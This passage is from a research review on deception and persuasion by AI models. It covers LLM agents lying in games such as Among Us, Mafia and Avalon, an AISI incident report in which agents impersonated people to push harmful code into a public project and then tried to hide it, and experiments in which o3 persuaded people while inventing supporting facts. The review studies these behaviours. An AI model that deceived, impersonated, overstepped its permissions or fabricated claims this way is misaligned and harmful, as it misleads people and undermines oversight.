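In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had copies of Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, play every role in a text version of *Among Us*. In the game, "crewmates" complete tasks around a map while "impostors" kill them. When a player reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors talk for three rounds and then vote on whether to eject someone. Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting every impostor, and impostors win once there are as many of them as crewmates. The researchers ran 1,100 games, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crewmates and impostors.

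Of the impostors' statements that counted as deceptive, 91.2% were vague or noncommittal, such as saying they had been near a room but hadn't really seen what happened. Only 2.2% were plain falsehoods. Google's Gemini classified the statements, and its labels matched those of human coders on 86% of a small sample. Vagueness suits a deceiver who is poor at mindreading, because it requires little knowledge of what the others have seen and gives them little to contradict.

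Impostors won more often than crewmates, but no type of deception, including vagueness, predicted which games they would win. Deceptive statements of all kinds were more common in games with more ejections, and the correlation was strongest for vague ones, at 0.56. Milkowski and Weninger conclude that the impostors used deception more to defend themselves under suspicion than to win. Part of the correlation may arise because games with more ejections also have more meetings, and so more talk of every kind.

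Lying probably does help impostors win. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment with the larger Llama-3.3-70B in which researchers altered the impostors' internal activity to make them more honest. The impostors' share of wins fell from 51% to 5% with one method and 20% with another. The researchers chose methods that caused no measurable loss of ability, so the impostors probably lost because they were honest. This is compatible with the earlier result, because an impostor has to hide its role to survive, but once it is doing so, further evasions may not help it.

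*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) tests how well deception holds up as evidence accumulates in another game, Mafia, in which two of ten players are secretly the mafia and kill the others. GPT-4o agents played 35 games, and GPT-4-Turbo then read the transcripts and tried to name the two mafia players. It did the same for 28 games played by people. The table shows how often it got at least one name right after reading up to a given day of the game.

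| Game day | AI players | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 46% |
| 2 | 51% | 57% |
| 3 | 69% | 74% |
| 4 | 78% | 63% |

Random guessing would score about 38% for the AI games and 40% for the human ones, so after one day the detector had no useful evidence against the AI liars. By the third day, it usually caught at least one. This supports the idea that deception becomes harder to sustain under questioning. But human liars also became easier to catch through the third day, so poor mindreading is not necessarily the cause. The fourth-day figures come from only nine AI games and eight human ones.

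Averaged across all days, the AI mafia were slightly harder to identify than the human mafia (52% against 59%). Kao and colleagues take this to mean that the models deceive better. That is hard to establish from these transcripts, because the AI players wrote about 110 words per message and the people wrote about six. The detector was also a language model, and might miss things a person would notice.

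More capable models may deceive more patiently. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) studied 188 games of *Avalon* between agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In the five-player version, three good players try to complete three of five missions, while two evil players secretly try to make missions fail. The evil players can also win at the end by identifying Merlin, a good player who knows who the evil players are. An evil player on the first mission can sabotage it immediately, or help it succeed and exploit the others' trust later.

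The evil players waited in 9 of 12 games when the model reasoned at medium or high effort. At low effort they waited in 27 of 76 games, or 36%, and in none of the six low-effort games from the same part of the experiment. Waiting makes sense only if the other players will draw the wrong conclusion from a successful mission, so it looks more like planning than a reaction to a cue. However, people who play *Avalon* already know the strategy well, so the model may have learned it from text. The evil players also had an instruction to deceive while appearing trustworthy. And waiting did not increase steadily with reasoning effort, since they waited in five of six games at medium effort and four of six at high.

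Ellawela also varied what the agents could remember. Some kept notes from previous games, including who had turned out to be evil. Evil players won 40 of 60 games when agents had these notes and 48 of 60 when they did not. This fits the reassuring argument, because victims who know a deceiver's past should be harder to fool. But the eight-game gap could be due to chance, and evil players still won two-thirds of the games when agents had notes.

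These victims were AI agents, which may be easier or harder to fool than people. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025), which tested agents against human players in *Avalon*, reports that language models had limited success on the evil side. The difference may come from the opponents, the instructions or the models, which are older than GPT-5.1. *Lies We Can See* (2026) warns that findings from such games depend on the model, its prompts and how it stores memories, and cannot be attributed to language models in general.

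### Agents that tried to deceive real developers

In the summer of 2026, AI agents tried to deceive people outside any game. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on cybersecurity challenges with open internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent posed as other people to persuade a developer to accept harmful code into a public software project.

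The developer refused. AISI describes no case in which an agent fooled anyone, and found no resulting real-world harm. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it tried to make its earlier activity look innocent and considered starting again under a new name.

The outcome fits the reassuring argument in one way, because a high-stakes deception failed against a knowledgeable target whose job included checking. But the case doesn't show that it failed because the agent misread its target. A reviewer who is careful with all unfamiliar code would also turn away a liar with excellent social understanding. When challenged, the agent adjusted its behaviour to what others had noticed, so its response was not a fixed reflex. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. An agent that can try again with a new identity also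 loses less from exposure than a human fraudster would.

The conditions were unusual because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means. It is unclear when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Stokel-Walker interviewed for *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, sees the behaviour as an old problem in which a system finds an unexpected way to reach its goal. She thinks talk of agents "going rogue" risks hiding the human decisions that made the behaviour possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes when these seem useful. Either way, the agent deceived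 people without being instructed to, and human checking stopped the deception.

### Which harms the argument covers

The argument is most convincing for deceptions that must last, face repeated probing by a capable person, and do most of their damage late. An AI agent might need to hide sabotage from a security team for months, or win an investor's trust before a large transfer. In such cases a shortcut has many chances to fail, and the victim has reason and time to check. This weakness persists in at least some reasoning models, as o3's trouble with a rational target shows, but GPT-5.1's patience in *Avalon* suggests that we should not count on every new model having it.

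For brief encounters the argument offers little protection. Take the illustrative lie that passes each independent check with probability 0.9. Only 35% of such lies survive ten checks, but 90% survive the first. If the victim hands over a password after one check, nine lies in ten have already done their damage. Even a lie that is bound to fail passes an average of

p / (1 − p) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

checks before the one that exposes it. Whether this is reassuring depends on what the deceiver can gain in the meantime, and on how many other people it can approach.

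Checks also protect people only if someone carries them out. Shi and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted court papers citing cases that a language model had made up, beginning with *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. The made-up cases were errors with no known intent behind them, and anyone who looked them up would have found that they did not exist. Courts sanctioned the lawyers, who had relied on the citations before checking them.

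## Persuading people without modelling them: the MindGames experiments

The reassuring argument assumes that a persuader who cannot work out what someone knows and wants will struggle to change that person's mind. A game called MindGames tests this. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced the game with a computer program as the target of persuasion, which responds only to relevant facts. In 2026, Moore and colleagues replaced the program with people. When OpenAI's o3 had to find out for itself what the target knew and wanted, it persuaded the program in 6% of games and people in about half.

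### How the game works

Moore and colleagues illustrate the game with an example in which two players discuss three proposals for AI policy, A, B and C. Each proposal will increase, decrease or have no effect on three things: the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these facts and has eight short messages to get the target to choose A. The target knows only five and at first prefers C.

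This target likes safety, speed and trust. It gives a proposal one point for each increase in something it likes, takes one away for each decrease, and ignores effects it doesn't know about. The table follows the example, with made-up starting scores.

| What the persuader has told the target | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
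| Also that C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also that B speeds up development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

In the second row A and C are tied, and the program keeps whichever it preferred first. The persuader wins by revealing the facts about A and C together, but loses by also revealing the two facts about B. Telling the target everything never works, because the researchers built each game so that a fully informed target would choose a proposal the persuader doesn't want. Talking only about A doesn't work either. The target's likes and dislikes also change from game to game, so no single message works in all of them.

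In the "revealed" version of the task, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes, and one well-chosen message is enough to win. In the "hidden" version, the persuader has to realise that the target may have different information and values, ask what they are, predict how each fact would change the target's choice, and then mention some facts and leave out others. Moore and colleagues treat this as a test of planning theory of mind, the ability Grace used when she sent Harold south with the promise of a T-shirt.

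The program, which the researchers call a "naively rational" bot, answers questions truthfully but never volunteers information. It accepts the facts it is given and makes no inferences about what the persuader might be leaving out. Flattery, repetition and emotional appeals have no effect on it. GPT-4o identifies the facts and questions in each message, and fixed rules determine everything else the bot does. In the 2025 study, the game also prevented persuaders from giving the bot false information about the proposals.

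### Winning by luck

With three proposals to choose from, one might expect a persuader to win a third of games by chance. But the target starts out preferring a different proposal, and too much information sends it to another one the persuader doesn't want. The researchers therefore calculated how often a persuader would win by stating facts at random. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two spoil the result and five make no difference. If the persuader states *n* facts, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is

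P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part, (7/9)ⁿ, is the chance of avoiding both spoiling facts. That leaves seven facts, and the part in brackets is the chance that the persuader's choices from those seven include both necessary ones. Each necessary fact has a (6/7)ⁿ chance of never coming up, so the formula subtracts this twice. It then adds back (5/7)ⁿ, because the subtraction double-counts the cases where neither comes up.

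The chance of winning is 2.5% with two random facts, peaks at about 7.5% with six, and falls to 3.4% with twelve. Moore and colleagues rounded chance up to 10% for the experiments with the bot and used 7.5% for those with people. They point out that a persuader could beat chance with a simple strategy that involves no theory of mind, so beating chance rules out only luck.

### The 2025 study with o1-preview

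The 2025 study compared 124 people with several language models over about 200 games in each version. People persuaded the bot in 29% of hidden games. The success rate of OpenAI's o1-preview was 11 percentage points lower and not reliably better than chance. But in revealed games, o1-preview won 78% and people won 22%.

DeepSeek's R1, another reasoning model, won about 70% of revealed games. GPT-4o and two Llama models, which are not reasoning models, won 20% or fewer. In hidden games they all did about as badly as o1-preview. Reasoning evidently helped a model choose the right facts once it knew what was in the target's mind, but did not lead it to find that out.

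o1-preview went wrong from its first message, which stated 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people, and asked less about what the bot knew and liked. None of the people had won after one message, but 20% had after three and 29% had after eight. The models did about as well with one message as with eight. In about an eighth of its hidden games, o1-preview told the bot so much that the bot settled on its own best option and could no longer be persuaded to change.

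The researchers then varied the instructions for the hidden game, running 20 games with each variation. A hint that the persuader might want to ask about preferences did not help. Adding an example of a successful game raised o1-preview's success rate from 20% to 60%. A fixed menu, which made it choose on every turn to ask a question, state a fact or do both, raised the rate to 80%, about the same as in revealed games.

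So o1-preview could use the answers when it asked questions, but it usually didn't ask. GPT-4.1 had a similar weakness in the inspection game. GPT-4o and the Llama models, however, asked more questions under these variations and still didn't win more games.

### o3 against the same bot

In 2026 Moore and colleagues repeated the bot experiment with o3, a newer reasoning model from April 2025, and compared it with the human results from the earlier study. o3 won 6% of hidden games and 65% of revealed ones, while people won 29% and 22%. The 6% is no better than chance. It is also close to the 7.4% that the formula gives for stating five random facts, about the number o3 stated per game.

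In one hidden game, for example, o3 opened by saying that proposal A would speed up development and raise public trust, and repeated this in its next two messages. It didn't ask how the bot felt about speed and trust until its fourth message, when it learned that the bot disliked both. o3 kept arguing, then brought up safety, which the bot also disliked, and claimed that the effect on safety was about three times as large as the others. The game doesn't assign sizes to effects, and the bot ignored the claim.

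In one hidden game about education policy, a person who won first asked the bot which proposal it preferred and what it liked. The bot disliked everything on the list. The person then compared proposals A and C on two points. A would increase student achievement and C would not affect it, so A was worse for the bot on that point. But A would reduce economic competitiveness, while C would increase it. The bot then switched to A.

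In hidden games with the bot, people averaged 6.1 questions and 2.5 stated facts, while o3 averaged 4.7 and 5.3. Moore and colleagues describe people's disclosures as surgical and o3's as scattershot. o3 also adapted less to how much information it already had. In revealed games, where the questions are unnecessary, people's average fell from 6.1 questions to 3.4, and o3's fell from 4.7 to 3.3.

### People as targets

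If persuasion depended on planning theory of mind, o3 should have failed with human targets too. Two further experiments tested this. In one, people played the bot's part: they were given a set of likes and dislikes, saw the same incomplete information as the bot, and could earn a $1 bonus for choosing the best proposal by those values. In the other, people used their own values, and a survey first asked whether they wanted each outcome to increase, decrease or stay the same. In both experiments, the targets talked either to o3 or to another person and didn't know which. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

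| Target | People, hidden | o3, hidden | People, revealed | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

In hidden games, o3's success rate rose from 6% with the bot to 51% with people playing the same role. Its lead over human persuaders in these games was not statistically significant in either experiment, so the safest conclusion is that it did about as well as they did. In revealed games, o3 did significantly better than people, whether the targets' values were assigned or their own. Moore and colleagues wrote in their February 2026 abstract that language models did better "across all conditions", but in a revised version they claim a significant advantage only for revealed games.

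o3 did not achieve this by learning to ask. The next table gives average counts for the hidden games.

| Target | Persuader | Questions | Facts stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | People | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| Rational bot | o3 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| People with assigned values | People | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| People with their own values | People | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| People with their own values | o3 | 0.6 | 5.1 |

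With role-playing targets, o3 asked a question in fewer than half of its hidden games and still won just over half of them. It asked more in the revealed games (2.2), where it could already see the answers. A persuader tracking what it still needed to know would ask more in the hidden games.

### Why messages that fail on the bot work on people

Moore and colleagues also worked out which proposal the bot would have chosen after reading each conversation between two people, or between a person and o3. In the hidden role-play games, o3's messages persuaded 51% of their human targets but would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. Human persuaders' messages persuaded 34% of their human targets and would also have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. People from the same recruitment site had won 29% of games against the bot by asking careful questions, but the persuaders with human targets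 mostly didn't ask such questions. This fits the suggestion by Ho and colleagues that people save planning for situations where habit fails.

Part of the gap comes from how the bot breaks ties. When two proposals look equally good, the bot keeps its initial preference, but a person may go along with the persuader. In 20% of the role-play games, the human target and the bot would have chosen different proposals that looked equally good on the information available. A persuader who left the target indifferent between the proposals could therefore win with an agreeable person and lose with the bot.

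Moore and colleagues offer two main explanations for the rest. One is that people cooperate. Unlike the bot, they volunteer what they know and want, for example by asking which option would do most for the environment. In effect, this turns a hidden game into a revealed one. It helps o3 more than it helps human persuaders, because o3 is good at choosing facts once it knows the target's values, while people find that hard even when they have all the information. Language models learn mostly from cooperative conversations, so they may be well suited to partners who volunteer information.

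But cooperation cannot be the whole explanation, because the facts persuaders chose would seldom have convinced the bot. If volunteered information had led persuaders to the right facts, those facts would have convinced the bot as well.

The other explanation is rhetoric. Human targets, unlike the bot, can change their minds about what matters, and in some conversations o3 tried to change the target's values instead of supplying missing facts. The gap in persuasion rates between human targets and the bot was widest when the people used their own values. Across hidden and revealed games combined, o3 persuaded 66% of these people, and the same messages would have persuaded the bot 12% of the time. For human persuaders, the figures were 45% and 4%.

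The researchers also suggest that o3 may have learned to associate long, information-heavy messages with success, but their supplementary analysis gives this idea little support. In the role-play games, o3's messages averaged about 40 words, compared with about 15 for people. Once the analysis controlled for whether the persuader was o3 or a person, longer messages were associated with fewer wins, and the number of facts made no clear difference. Message length and the number of facts therefore probably don't explain o3's advantage. However, o3 and people differed so much in message length that the analysis cannot cleanly separate the effect of length from the effect of persuader type.

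o3 evidently did not need to tailor its messages much here, though how much tailoring helps in political persuasion is a separate question. The weakness that ruined its performance against the rational bot hardly showed when its targets were human, which is a serious problem for the argument that shallow social understanding makes AI deception less dangerous.

### What the bot result says about o3

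Moore and colleagues conclude that people and o3 have different styles of theory of mind. People use both causal and associative theory of mind, and o3 may have only the associative kind. On this view, o3 did well in revealed games simply by matching the target's listed preferences with facts about the proposals.

This reading is plausible, but the experiment cannot establish it. The researchers list other possible causes of o3's failure in hidden games: trouble planning over several steps, trouble tracking who knows what, or a poor fit with a conversation partner that never volunteers anything. Someone used to helpful people might take the bot's silence as a sign that it had nothing to say. The o1-preview results also suggest that a model may be able to plan around a target's mental state but not do so unless it is given an example or a menu.

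Winning revealed games also took more than the word "associative" suggests. o3 had to tell the target two useful facts and hold back others that would have led the target to a different proposal. Moore and colleagues accept that this takes a basic level of planned intervention. o3 seems to have been able to work out how a fact would affect the target's mental state when it was shown that state, but unable or disinclined to investigate it when it was hidden.

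GPT-4o's reading of the messages also introduces some measurement error. When the researchers compared it with a human reader's on 74 messages, the two agreed on whether a message contained a question in 95% of cases and on whether it stated a fact in 89%. GPT-4o never found a fact where the human found none, but it missed the fact in 8 of the 34 messages that contained one. The bot cannot react to a fact that GPT-4o misses, which could lower a persuader's score, or raise it if that fact would have spoiled the game. The estimate that o3's messages would have won over the bot only 2% of the time depends on the same readings, but an error of this size could hardly account for the whole difference between 2% and 51%.

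Which account is right matters little for the danger that o3 poses to people, because o3 persuaded people even though it failed to persuade the bot.

### Small samples

The results with people come from far fewer games than those with the bot. The researchers first planned 200 games of each kind, then lowered the target to 100, and discarded more than half of the games they collected.

| Targets | Games collected | Unfinished | Unexpected first choice | Kept |
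|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with assigned values | 413 | 47 | 182 | 184 |
| People with their own values | 422 | 52 | 224 | 146 |

A first choice was unexpected if, before any conversation, the target did not pick the proposal that best fitted their values and information. Dropping these games made sense because some of the targets may have preferred the persuader's proposal from the start. But the results therefore describe people who were already choosing much as the bot would. When targets used their own values, this rule removed 72% of o3's completed hidden games and 78% of its revealed ones. The 94% success rate is 17 wins out of 18.

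o3 beat chance in hidden games with both groups of people, whether or not the dropped games are included. With those games included, o3 also did significantly better than people in revealed games with both groups, and in hidden games when targets used their own values. Without them, its lead in revealed games with own-value targets narrowly misses significance (p = 0.051) after correction for multiple tests. The jump from 43% to 94% when o3 could see the target's values is less secure. It is statistically significant only without the dropped games, and part of it may be noise from small samples of 23 and 18 games.

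In the bot experiment, some people won every game and others never won. The 2025 paper suggests that many participants had not fully understood the instructions. People's low average is therefore weaker evidence about human social skill than it seems, particularly in revealed games, where they did no better than in hidden ones.

### Persuasion, omission and invention

In the role-play games, human targets almost never made a worse choice than the bot would have made with the same information, and in 19% of games they made a better one. The researchers explain that in some games the proposal the persuader wanted was also better for the target than the initial proposal. So o3's success in this experiment did not come from tricking people into bad decisions.

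The targets also generally didn't end up with the best choice. Every game has a proposal that suits a fully informed target better than the persuader's, and the persuader can succeed only if the target doesn't learn this. Targets earned a $1 bonus for each best choice, but their bonuses averaged nine cents, which suggests that few of them found it. Comparing people with the bot shows whether they made sensible use of the information they had, but not what they lost because the persuader withheld information.

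The game rewards selective disclosure and does not require lying. Omission can also be deceptive, since leaving out the facts about B can make someone falsely believe that A is the best proposal for them. But Moore and colleagues measured what people chose, not whether they came away with false beliefs.

In the published conversations with people, o3 also made things up. A role-play game about school lunches covered only effects on the budget, student choice and animal welfare. The target preferred proposal A because it offered more choice. o3 replied that the extra options would lead to 15–20% food waste, which would use up the savings, and mentioned studies in which too many choices made children throw food away. The target wavered, then agreed to B. In a game about ocean energy, o3 described things that were not part of the game: turbines that shelter fish, a 2% payment to local towns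 and a forecast by analysts that coastal incomes would rise by 12%.

These claims were new to the targets, who could not check them. The researchers did not count how often o3 invented details or test whether this helped it win, so it is unclear from the experiments how much of its success came from falsehoods. Still, the experiments show that a model can fabricate support for its case without first learning what the other person believes.

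### Reflective targets and newer models

Moore and colleagues relate their findings to the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a psychological theory which holds that people judge an argument on its content when they have the motivation and ability to examine it. Otherwise they rely on superficial cues, such as how confident the speaker sounds. Relying on cues takes less effort and is what people usually do. The researchers predict that humans may be more persuasive than o3 when the target thinks carefully, because humans can find out what the target knows and build an argument around it.

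Nobody has tested this prediction. If it is right, the reassuring argument would apply to people such as the developer who refused the AI agent's harmful code, but much less to someone making a casual decision. The bot experiment is only weak evidence for it, because a reflective person may ask probing questions that reveal a good deal about themselves, which the bot never does. A familiar argument can also survive careful thought if it is good.

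No one appears to have repeated the MindGames experiments with a model newer than o3. This matters most for the hidden games against the bot, where a later model might have learned to question its target. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* assesses whether language models can plan actions that give others particular beliefs, a skill related to questioning someone in conversation but not the same. A model that could question a target well and talk as persuasively as o3 would have neither of the limits that the bot and the reflective target are supposed to expose.

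The closest follow-up, *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), measured persuasion but did not test how well GPT-5 understood the people it was talking to. GPT-5 argued against people's initial opinions, and after each of its messages people reported how much they agreed with the claim under discussion. GPT-5 changed their opinions more than a conversation on an unrelated topic did. This held for general claims (such as that social media are making people stupid), for personal decisions (such as whether to leave a job), and in both spoken and written conversations.

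It did find that the average effect combined two different responses. Of 84 people whose opinions the researchers tracked through the conversation, 44 hardly changed their minds. The other 40 changed their minds considerably early on, then drifted partly back. The MindGames averages could also combine different responses, with o3's approach working well on some people and hardly at all on others.

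Repeating MindGames with language models playing the human targets would be cheaper, but this study suggests the results could mislead. GPT-5.4 rated how human the targets' behaviour looked on a scale from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80, and an ordinary language model playing a person scored about 65. A naive persuader also swayed the ordinary model too easily. A simulation that kept an explicit record of the target's beliefs and updated it after every message scored 81.

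## Why simple tactics work on people in ordinary situations

In the hidden version of MindGames, o3 persuaded about half of its human targets while asking them very little. It succeeded partly because people tend to believe what others tell them, give most messages little thought, and are bad at spotting lies even when they try. These weaknesses are so common that a deceiver can exploit them without knowing anything about a particular victim.

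### Trust as the default

According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people don't normally consider whether a statement is honest. They accept it unless something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) gives the example of experiments in which a research assistant poses as another participant, and the real participants almost never suspect it.

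People asked to spot lies do only slightly better than chance. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without special training or equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They correctly classified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. Levine thinks even this overstates how well people detect lies in everyday life, because the researcher's question makes them think about deception. Without some prompt, he argues, their accuracy at detecting lies in real time approaches zero.

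People judged written transcripts about as accurately as recordings with sound, so having only text, as in a typical chat with a language model, does not seem to put them at a disadvantage. They rated the person they were talking to as truthful 65% of the time, compared with about 56% when they watched someone talk to a third party. Professionals such as police officers and judges did no better than other people on the same messages. However, the liars in these studies were all human, and a language model's lies may be detectable in other ways.

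Trusting people is usually sensible. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 messages are lies, and someone judges each message with the accuracy Bond and DePaulo found. They would catch about 24 of the lies but also reject about 370 of the 950 honest messages, so only 6% of their accusations would be right. Levine argues that trusting people is worthwhile wherever most people are honest and being fooled does little damage, as is the case in most human communication.

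Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, mention a rival to the theory that people believe by default. In this rival theory, people who lack reliable cues make an educated guess that a message is honest because most messages are. The theories disagree about whether people consider deception at all. Under both, a lie benefits from the honesty of the messages around it, without any effort from the liar.

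### Messages that get little thought

People also save effort when someone tries to persuade them. In the Elaboration Likelihood Model, which Moore and colleagues used to interpret their results, weighing the arguments is the "central route" to persuasion and relying on simple cues is the "peripheral route". Petty and Cacioppo (1986) explain in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* that nobody has time to examine every message, so people make more effort when being right matters more to them.

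Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested this with 145 students at the University of Missouri. Each student heard a recording which argued that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam before they could graduate. The researchers varied three things:

- **Involvement.** The change would take effect either the next year, when it could affect the students, or in ten years, when it could not.
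- **Source.** The recording drew on a report either by a national commission on higher education or by a class at a local high school.
- **Arguments.** The case for the exam rested either on statistics and other data or on opinions and anecdotes. Both versions had eight arguments and were equally long.

The table gives the students' average attitudes as standardised scores, where a higher number means more support for the exam. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

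| Arguments and source | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, from the commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong, from the school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak, from the commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak, from the school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

Students whom the exam could affect responded to the arguments and largely ignored the source. The source mattered more to the other students, and weak arguments from the commission persuaded them almost as well as strong ones. Each group had about 18 students, so some of the differences between individual groups could be due to chance, but the overall pattern was statistically significant. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found the same pattern with magazine advertisements in which sports celebrities or ordinary citizens endorsed the product.

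People can also treat the number of arguments as a cue. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes an experiment in which people who were apparently not thinking hard agreed more with a message that contained nine arguments than with one that contained three. A language model can produce nine arguments as easily as three, and can adopt the tone of an expert on any subject, without knowing what the reader believes.

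Petty and Cacioppo hold that opinions formed in response to cues fade sooner, give way more easily to counterarguments and predict behavior less well. These weaknesses matter to a deceiver who needs lasting support, but much less to one who needs a single payment or password.

### Counting the people a tactic deceives

If ordinary situations are where a simple tactic works, its total effect depends on how common they are. The expected number of people it deceives is

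E = N × Σ fᵢ sᵢ

Here *N* is the number of people the deceiver contacts, *fᵢ* is the share of contacts in situation *i*, and *sᵢ* is the tactic's success rate in that situation. The sum is the tactic's coverage.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, two deceivers each contact a million people. One uses a shortcut that works 40% of the time in ordinary situations, which make up 90% of contacts, and never works in other situations. The other is a skilled mindreader who succeeds half the time in every situation.

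| Deceiver | Success in ordinary situations (90%) | Success in rare situations (10%) | People deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut user | 40% | 0% | 360,000 |
| Mindreader | 50% | 50% | 500,000 |

The shortcut user always fails in rare situations but still deceives 72% as many people as the mindreader. It could deceive just as many by contacting about 1.39 million people instead of 1 million, which software could do with little difficulty.

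Contacting more people would not help the shortcut user deceive one particular person in a rare situation, such as an auditor examining a company's accounts. The shortcut user has no chance of deceiving the auditor, while the mindreader has a 50% chance.

The total harm also depends on how much damage each deception does. If deceiving someone in a rare situation does 100 times as much damage as deceiving someone in an ordinary one, the shortcut user causes 360,000 units of harm, while the mindreader causes 450,000 in ordinary situations and another 5 million in rare ones. The shortcut user then does only about 7% as much harm as the mindreader. Shallow understanding makes deception much less dangerous if most of the potential harm lies in unusual situations with well-defended targets, but only a little less dangerous if the harm is spread across everyday encounters.

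### Political persuasion with and without personal information

Experiments can test how much a persuader gains from knowing the individual. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

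In some conversations, the model received personal information about the participant. The simplest method gave it the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. More elaborate methods trained the model, or a second model that chose among its replies, on data that also covered age, gender, party and other characteristics. Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point in any study. The average persuasive effect across all conditions was 9.4 points.

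The choice of tactic mattered more. The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, and an instruction to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Two others, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the basic instruction. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing draws out the listener's experiences. Both depend heavily on the individual, so a persuader with good social understanding might benefit from them. The models may simply have carried them out badly.

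The most persuasive conversations contained many checkable claims, and each additional one was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Differences in the number of claims accounted for an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across conditions. This resembles the earlier finding about nine arguments and three, but people may have considered the claims and found them convincing rather than merely counting them.

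Personal information added little, even though it supplied much of what a good mindreader would otherwise have to find out, including the person's opinion and the reasons for it. If persuasion depended on fitting the argument to the individual, this information should have made a large difference. The most likely explanation is that people who hold the same opinion find many of the same arguments convincing, so a model can do well with arguments that work on most of them.

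This conclusion has limits. A model without personal information could still read and respond to what the participant wrote, so the experiment measured only the value of the extra information. Political debate may also be unusually forgiving, because an argument that fails to persuade seldom hurts the speaker's case much. In MindGames, by contrast, a single badly chosen fact could lose the game, and o3 did better when it could see what the target valued. Fraud can also require personal information, since a fraudster can't impersonate someone's boss without knowing who the boss is.

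### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive through training. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a "reward model", which predicted how much each reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model produced at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This increased the persuasive effect of the open models they tested by 2.32 points. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, went from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. The gain for leading commercial models averaged only 0.63 points. Training models to imitate successful conversations had no clear effect.

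The reward model works somewhat like a social habit, because it favours the kinds of reply that have changed people's minds before. It doesn't need an explicit account of what the listener thinks, although its input includes the conversation so far, and it might pick up something about the person from that.

The researchers then used another language model to check 466,769 claims. It rated 81% of them as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The claims were usually less accurate where persuasion was greater.

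| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model added to open models | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |

When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Almost 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

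Falsehood does not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across conditions, inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. Models that produce many claims probably just make more mistakes. If so, these falsehoods are not functional deception, which persists because it creates false beliefs. But someone who believes a false claim is equally wrong whether or not the falsehood made the model more persuasive.

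A month later, between 36% and 42% of the change produced by GPT-4o remained. It is unclear how far this applies outside an experiment, because the participants were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through a long political discussion full of facts.

### When the result is a false belief

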